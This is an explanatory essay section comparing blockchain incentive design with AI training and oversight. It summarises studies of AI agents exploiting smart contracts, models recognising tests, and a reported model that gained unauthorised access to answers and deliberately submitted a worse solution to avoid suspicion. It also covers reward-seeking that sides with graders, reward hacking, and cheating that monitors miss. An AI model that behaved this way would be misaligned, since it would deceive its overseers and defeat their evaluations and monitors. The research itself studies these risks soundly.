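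*AgentValve* (2026) describes a proposed standard for public registers of AI agents, which has been in use on Ethereum since January 2026. Agents can register an identity, leave feedback about each other and ask for independent checks of their work. According to measurements that *AgentValve* cites, the feedback rarely includes evidence that the two parties did business, and anyone can manipulate the scores very cheaply. The register also doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose, so an agent that relied on a seller's score could pay any amount to a fraudulent seller.

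*Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains when reputation keeps an agent honest. Suppose an agent earns $100 a month because of its reputation and has one chance to steal $1,000. If it would need a year to rebuild that reputation under a new name, stealing would cost it $1,200 in lost income, more than it would gain. If rebuilding took two months, stealing would cost only $200. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends deposits as well as reputation, which brings back the problem of making the deposit large enough.

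*AgentValve* proposes limiting payments to a group of sellers according to how much trust honest agents have placed in the group. A fraudster could create many identities within the group and have them vouch for each other, but this wouldn't raise the limit. Blockchain designers face the same problem, known as a Sybil attack, and use similar defences. The blockchain record is therefore a fairly direct guide to overseeing agents that trade with strangers.

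### Advantages on the AI's side

Blockchain participants are tested in live use, with real money at stake, so there is no separate test for them to behave well in. An AI model, however, may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 runs on average. Running 3,000 tests would then have a 95 percent chance of revealing a violation, but only a 26 percent chance if the model recognized nine in ten tests and always followed the rule in those.

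*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models do notice such things. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, and wrote what the user wanted. The paper also cites an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models don't always put such thoughts into words. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one.

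Copies of one model are also less independent than a blockchain's operators. Suppose a reviewer has a 5 percent chance of missing a flaw. Three reviewers who make independent mistakes will all miss it about once in 8,000, but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it once in 20. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a similar point about the survival of AI agents. If every copy follows the same policy and faces the same situation, adding copies does not reduce the risk that users will reject them all.

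Finally, a smart contract can lose only the money it holds, and people sometimes recover it, as they did by forking Ethereum after the attack on The DAO. Some of the harm an AI could do has no such limit. If an agent helped someone release a dangerous virus, for example, nobody could undo the infections.

### AI agents as attackers

Researchers can test how well AI agents exploit smart contracts by copying a blockchain onto a private computer and measuring how much simulated money an agent can take.

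In a study carried out with Anthropic and published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models found working attacks on 207 of the contracts (51 percent) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

The models' training data might have included descriptions of some of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues separately tested the models on 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. The three strongest models together exploited 19 of them (56 percent) and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2 percent of these contracts, for about $5,000. The simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months, although two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the final sum.

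Xiao and colleagues also had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, so an attacker using it would have made a profit of only $218. But the computation Anthropic's models needed for each successful attack had fallen by about two thirds in under six months. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently exploited it.

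*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with 12 attacks reported since the start of 2026, including the one on Truebit. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the amount taken doubled about every 0.7 months.

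OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm found a similar trend with a different set of contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5 scored 33.3 percent at exploiting them, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later, scored 71.0 percent.

The models were worse at defence than at attack. In the first version of the test, the best model for detection found 45.6 percent of the 120 flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI suggests that attacking is easier for agents because the goal is clear and they can keep trying until they have taken all the money. When looking for flaws, the agents sometimes stopped after finding one.

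The test has faults. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws labelled as high severity in the test could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI also had no reliable way to judge flaws that a model reported but human auditors hadn't, so the scores may understate how well the models find flaws. Neither fault is likely to explain why the attack score doubled in six months.

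Defenders can use the same models and spend less. Searching a contract with GPT-5 cost about $1.22. An attacker who didn't know which contracts were flawed would have had to search about 1,400 of them to find one, while an owner only has to search its own and could do so a hundred times for $122. But the search only helps if someone acts on the result, and Xiao and colleagues could find no way to contact the developer of one of the flawed contracts.

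The researchers told the AI agents to attack, so these tests measure whether agents can attack, not whether they would choose to. Most of the flaws that Xiao and colleagues describe are coding mistakes rather than badly designed payoffs.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, is more directly about incentives. It describes language models trained in four games with hidden loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade their own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. In Vaid's experiments, most agents likewise cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. So AI agents can exploit rules as human attackers did, sometimes without instructions.

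### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that learned what they intended.

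Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

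Each copy then received programming tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. This supports the case for incentives in part, because the late version broke fewer promises than the early one when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. But the late version's honesty depended on the grader, so a badly designed reward would do more damage to that version.

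Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leaders. The results changed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders' wishes in particular. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

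These results cover only programming tasks, and a model may seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the reward seeking in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat in training but carried the habit over only to similar tasks.

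Developers could have less power to change a model's aims if the model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving may teach it only that graders punish that behaviour in that setting. Its aims would stay the same, and it might misbehave again where it expected no grader. The developer would then be in much the same position as a blockchain designer, who can change what people earn but not what they want.

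### How far training resembles a market

Profitable strategies spread in a market because people copy them and successful traders have more money to trade with, whereas training directly reinforces high-scoring behaviour, regardless of the model's goals.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for this process. The framework separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing each instance.

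Training can spread a trait without rewarding it. If a model's more careful attempts also happen to mention the grader, training that rewards careful work will make those mentions more common too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this in a small simulation, where a trait had no effect on the score but tended to accompany good answers. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success, closely tracked how common the trait became.

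This way of thinking also suggests why reward-seeking might grow. When a model trains on many kinds of tasks, a trick that suits one kind helps only occasionally, but working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them, so training can strengthen reward-seeking more often. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a simple mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at first. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of training. Developers who use more varied tasks to make a model more capable may therefore also make it more likely to seek reward.

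But new strategies arrive differently in training than in a market. A newcomer to a blockchain can bring a strategy that no current participant has tried, as Qubic did with selfish mining on Monero. In the simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could spread only if some attempt displayed it, however well it might have scored.

Rare behaviour also spreads slowly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much training strengthens a behaviour with each batch of attempts:

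gain = constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × how far those attempts score above average.

By this formula, a cheat that appears in one attempt in ten gains strength 100 times as fast as an equally profitable cheat that appears in one in 1,000. The slow growth of a rare cheat can warn a designer, but there is no such warning in a market, because the first person to find a loophole can empty a treasury in a single transaction.

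Developers can also use the formula to predict behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The Beam report found that predictions were more accurate when they combined how common a behaviour already was with how much the reward favoured it. These combined predictions were also correct about how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. A blockchain designer, by contrast, can't measure how often future participants will try a strategy.

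Penalties can encourage undetectable cheating both on blockchains and in AI training. A fine for detected cheating leaves undetected cheating as profitable as before, so people have a reason to switch to it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that a penalized model can likewise learn to cheat in ways its monitor can't detect.

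Their remedy has no equivalent on a blockchain, which can take a dishonest trader's deposit but can't remove what the trader has learned. When the monitor catches the model cheating, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of its parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

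Once a model is in use, it can behave more like a newcomer to a market. It can read about a trick, copy one from another agent or work one out itself, all without further training. A reward-seeking model can also change its behaviour as soon as it believes the payoffs have changed, as a trader would. If the trend in o3 holds for other models, the comparison with blockchains will become more accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning.
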